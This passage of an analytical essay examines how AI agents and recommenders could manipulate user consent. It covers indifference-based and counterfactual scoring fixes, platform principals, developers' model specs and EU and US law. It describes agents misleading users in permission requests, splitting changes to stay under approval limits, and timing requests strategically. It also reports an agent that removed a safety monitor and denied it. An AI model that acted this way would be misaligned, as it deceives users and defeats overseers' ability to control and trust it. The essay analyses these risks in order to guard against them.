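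A system can get a user's permission without lying, because even the layout of a request can matter a great deal. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) reports a small field experiment on the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by about 22 percentage points. People designed those notices, but a trained agent could find similar tricks by trial and error, much as some chat assistants trained on simulated ratings learned to talk users out of a trip they couldn't book.

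An agent could also time its request for when the user is more likely to agree, such as late on a Friday or just after it had done the user a favour. If it needed permission only for large changes, it could split a large change into smaller ones that each fell below the limit. Or it could spend weeks persuading the user that such changes were harmless before it asked.

Agency law partly addresses this problem. Under the *Restatement*, a principal's consent to otherwise disloyal conduct counts only if the agent acted in good faith, disclosed the important facts and dealt fairly. The manager's approval of "simplify the help pages" would fail that test, because the request left out the one fact that would have changed the answer. This is a good standard for judging permission afterwards, but it deters an agent only if somebody discovers the violation and the discovery affects the agent's score.

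### Could an indifference method protect the answer?

Indifference methods were designed for events that an agent can influence, so they seem suited to a principal's answer to a request for permission. The obvious approach is to subtract whatever the assistant gains from a yes. At the help desk, permission to hide the form raises the score from 7 to 10, so the designers would subtract 3 whenever the manager agreed. The assistant would then expect a score of 7 however it phrased the request.

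A full correction would also remove the agent's reason to ask for permission. Let $G$ be what the agent gains from permission, $q$ the chance that the principal will agree, and $c$ a small penalty for each interruption. Without a correction, asking is worth $qG - c$. With a full correction, it is worth $-c$, so the agent never asks, even when the principal would gladly agree.

Designers could try leaving the agent a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gain, which makes asking worth

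$$\varepsilon q G - c.$$

Suppose the assistant could also ask to issue refunds, which would cut complaints to 2 and raise the score from 7 to 8. The manager would agree to this 90% of the time. If $c$ is 0.1, asking to issue refunds is worthwhile only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.11. The misleading request to hide the form is worthwhile whenever $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.04, so any $\varepsilon$ large enough to prompt the useful request also rewards the misleading one. Changing $\varepsilon$ can't fix this, because for any positive value the agent does better with a higher $q$.

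A counterfactual score works better here. The designers write a standard, plain description of each kind of request and score the assistant as though the manager had heard that description, whatever words the assistant used. This fixes the chance of approval at 5% for hiding the form and 90% for refunds. Asking about the form is then worth $0.05 \times 3 - 0.1 = 0.05$, and asking about refunds is worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The assistant has a good reason to ask about refunds, hardly any reason to ask about the form, and nothing to gain from clever wording. The manager's real answer would still decide what the assistant may do.

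This method requires designers to predict how people would answer the plain question. A large platform could ask a random sample of its users. An assistant that works with one person's files has no such sample, and its record of that person's past answers may already reflect the assistant's influence.

It may be simpler not to let the agent word its own permission requests. Ordinary software can generate each request from the action itself, so that the user sees "delete these 212 files" instead of the agent's description of a tidier folder. In 2025, OpenAI proposed something close to this, a record with set fields for the tools an assistant may use, a cutoff time and a maximum cost, which the platform could check and enforce. A fixed form doesn't stop an agent from choosing when to ask or persuading the user beforehand. Developers would have to limit those separately, for example by collecting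 requests and showing them at set times.

The cleaner solution is to keep the agent from gaining by the change. If the help desk used its revised score, which counts complaints as if the form had stayed visible, the assistant would gain nothing from permission to hide the form and would have no motive to mislead anyone about it. A permission rule is much safer as an addition to a good objective than as a replacement for one.

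### When the change alters the person who answers

Consent is hardest to interpret when it permits a system to change the user. Time limits on permission wouldn't help Bob, for example, because once he had become a conspiracy theorist, he would agree to every renewal.

Making the first answer permanent would protect Bob, but it would also bind someone who had come to love birdwatching to their earlier tastes. Requiring a person's earlier and later selves to agree, roughly as ParetoUD does, would rule out lessons that a student dreads at first.

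OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec addresses part of this question. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under this principle, a prediction that Bob would later be grateful wouldn't justify a recommender converting him.

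The principle leaves open how much a model may do to bring about the user's decision. Pointing out the risks of an angry email is a way of changing the user's mind. A user can make this more acceptable by choosing the direction of the change beforehand, as Diana would if she asked an AI trainer to make her exercise more. She would have agreed to the change before the trainer influenced her, and she could judge its methods separately from its results.

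### Whose permission counts on a platform?

So far, the principal and the user have mostly been the same person, but on a social network they are different. The platform builds the recommender, chooses its objective and gives it instructions, so the platform is the principal, and users are part of the environment that the recommender can change. If a rule required only the principal's permission, the platform could authorise its recommender to reshape users' tastes. To protect users, the rule has to require their permission as well.

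Chat assistants have several principals, and the companies that build the assistants rank them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within their own applications, and users direct its work within both sets of limits. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec gives the example of a shop that tells its assistant not to mention rival stores. If a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, the assistant should decline and offer to talk about the shop's own.

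*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its model to have, limits this kind of ranking. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict how it helps users but may not turn it against users' basic interests, for example by having it manipulate them with false urgency. The constitution is less clear about conflicts with Anthropic itself. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how loyalty to the company would affect Claude's answers to people comparing it with competitors, or to researchers critical of Anthropic.

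Such conflicts already occur. Platformer reported that engagement fell when OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic in 2025, and that the company spent much of the rest of the year trying to raise it without bringing back the old problems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment is useful, but the word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI decide which time counts as beneficial.

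A user's acceptance of the terms of service is a poor argument for letting a platform change that user's tastes, because a clause about personalised content doesn't describe such a change. It is a reasonable argument for letting the platform choose posts that match the user's existing tastes, since users know that the feed is personalised and can leave. The standard OpenAI set for its own assistant in 2025 requires a scope to be clear and mutually understood. Few people who click "I agree" understand that they might be authorising a change in their political views, and the platform can't say in advance what the change would be.

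The platform could also point out that, after signing up, users who dislike where the feed is heading can skip posts until it improves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much effort this takes. In the model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to start on an item, an impulsive part decides how long to stay, and the system maximises the time spent.

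One of Shirali's examples is a user who wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for ten songs on average and calm music for four. Even if she always accepts calm music, the platform does better by recommending the singer unless she turns the singer down more than 60% of the time. Each time she does, she rejects music she likes and gets nothing.

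Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. In a simplified case, suppose each session with the singer is worth 1 to her, each session of calm music is worth 2, and the platform switches to calm music after five refusals. Refusing then benefits her only if she plans for more than ten recommendations. Shirali proves that each type of user has a threshold like this. Users who don't look far enough ahead to steer the system end up serving its objective.

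An explicit signal lets users steer a feed with much less sacrifice. Shirali considers a button whose only function is to show that the user has chosen to spend a little effort on objecting. If each press lowers her utility by 0.1 and she can go on listening while she objects, five presses lower it by 0.5 in total, and she is better off overall by the sixth recommendation. This theoretical result assumes that the user's interests stay the same throughout a session, so it doesn't apply to a feed that changes them. But it does weaken the claim that continued use amounts to consent, since many users who would prefer a different feed would lose too much by showing it through their clicks.

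### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models do more in the world, they need to use judgment where their instructions run out, which is an argument for implied authority. Newsroom America reports that the new edition also says more about controlling side effects and telling users about them.

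Controlling side effects used to be a "root" principle, which neither users nor developers could override, but is now a "user-level" one, which a user can explicitly waive. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports the view of Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. The change fits the first premise, since users are entitled to decide about their own surroundings. It also makes the user's answer more valuable to an agent that would gain from a waiver.

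Other, firmer parts require a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment than on a formal record of permissions. It asks Claude to stay within what its principals have asked for and authorised, and to be especially careful with destructive actions, because stopping to ask is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. It also asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit and not out of compulsion.

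Anthropic says that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and a week before the new edition it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

The documents also describe how a model should behave, not how its developer rewards it. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it doesn't cover the whole training process. A user who reads that the model shouldn't flatter them still can't know whether their approval or return visits affected its training.

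### What the law requires

Governments have approached the problem in different ways, and few of their rules involve asking the person whose tastes might change.

| Rule | What it does | Whose permission matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | Nobody's in advance, but users can switch |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Nobody's, since the ban has no general exception for consent |
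| California and New York laws on "addictive feeds" | Restrict personalised feeds for children | A parent's |

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed without profiling. Platforms may still make the personalised feed the default, so users can opt out, but their permission isn't required. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram stay on a feed without profiling, after the apps had kept returning them to the personalised one. A feed without profiling can still maximise engagement, for example by showing everyone whatever is most popular, and it can still change what people like.

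Article 25 of the same law addresses manipulated consent more directly. It bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. It doesn't cover practices already governed by EU data-protection or consumer law, so many consent notices fall outside it.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that its system had no incentive to distort anyone's choices. But a recommender that showed people popular posts and gradually shifted their politics would probably fall outside the ban, because the ban covers only those techniques and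 only significant harm.

The two American laws, both from 2024, come closest to requiring explicit permission. They bar platforms from giving a child a feed based on the child's personal data unless a parent agrees, though children can still see posts from accounts they follow. New York's law also forbids platforms to make the service worse for children whose parents refuse, so platforms can't use that threat to pressure parents into agreeing. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, who published a draft of the rules in September 2025, issues the final version.

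In the same month, a federal appeals court refused to block California's restriction on feeds for all platforms at once. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large platforms, had argued that choosing posts is speech. The court left individual platforms free to bring their own challenges, because whether choosing posts is speech may depend on how a particular feed works. It did block a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from children by default.

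Parents under these laws agree to a personalised feed in general without learning what it is likely to change, and the child, whose tastes are at stake, has no say. Extending the same requirement to adults would at least mean asking the person affected. But if each platform wrote its own request and earned more when users agreed, the result would probably resemble the tracking notices that Nouwens and colleagues studied. Lawmakers would have to set the wording of the request as well as require platforms to make it.
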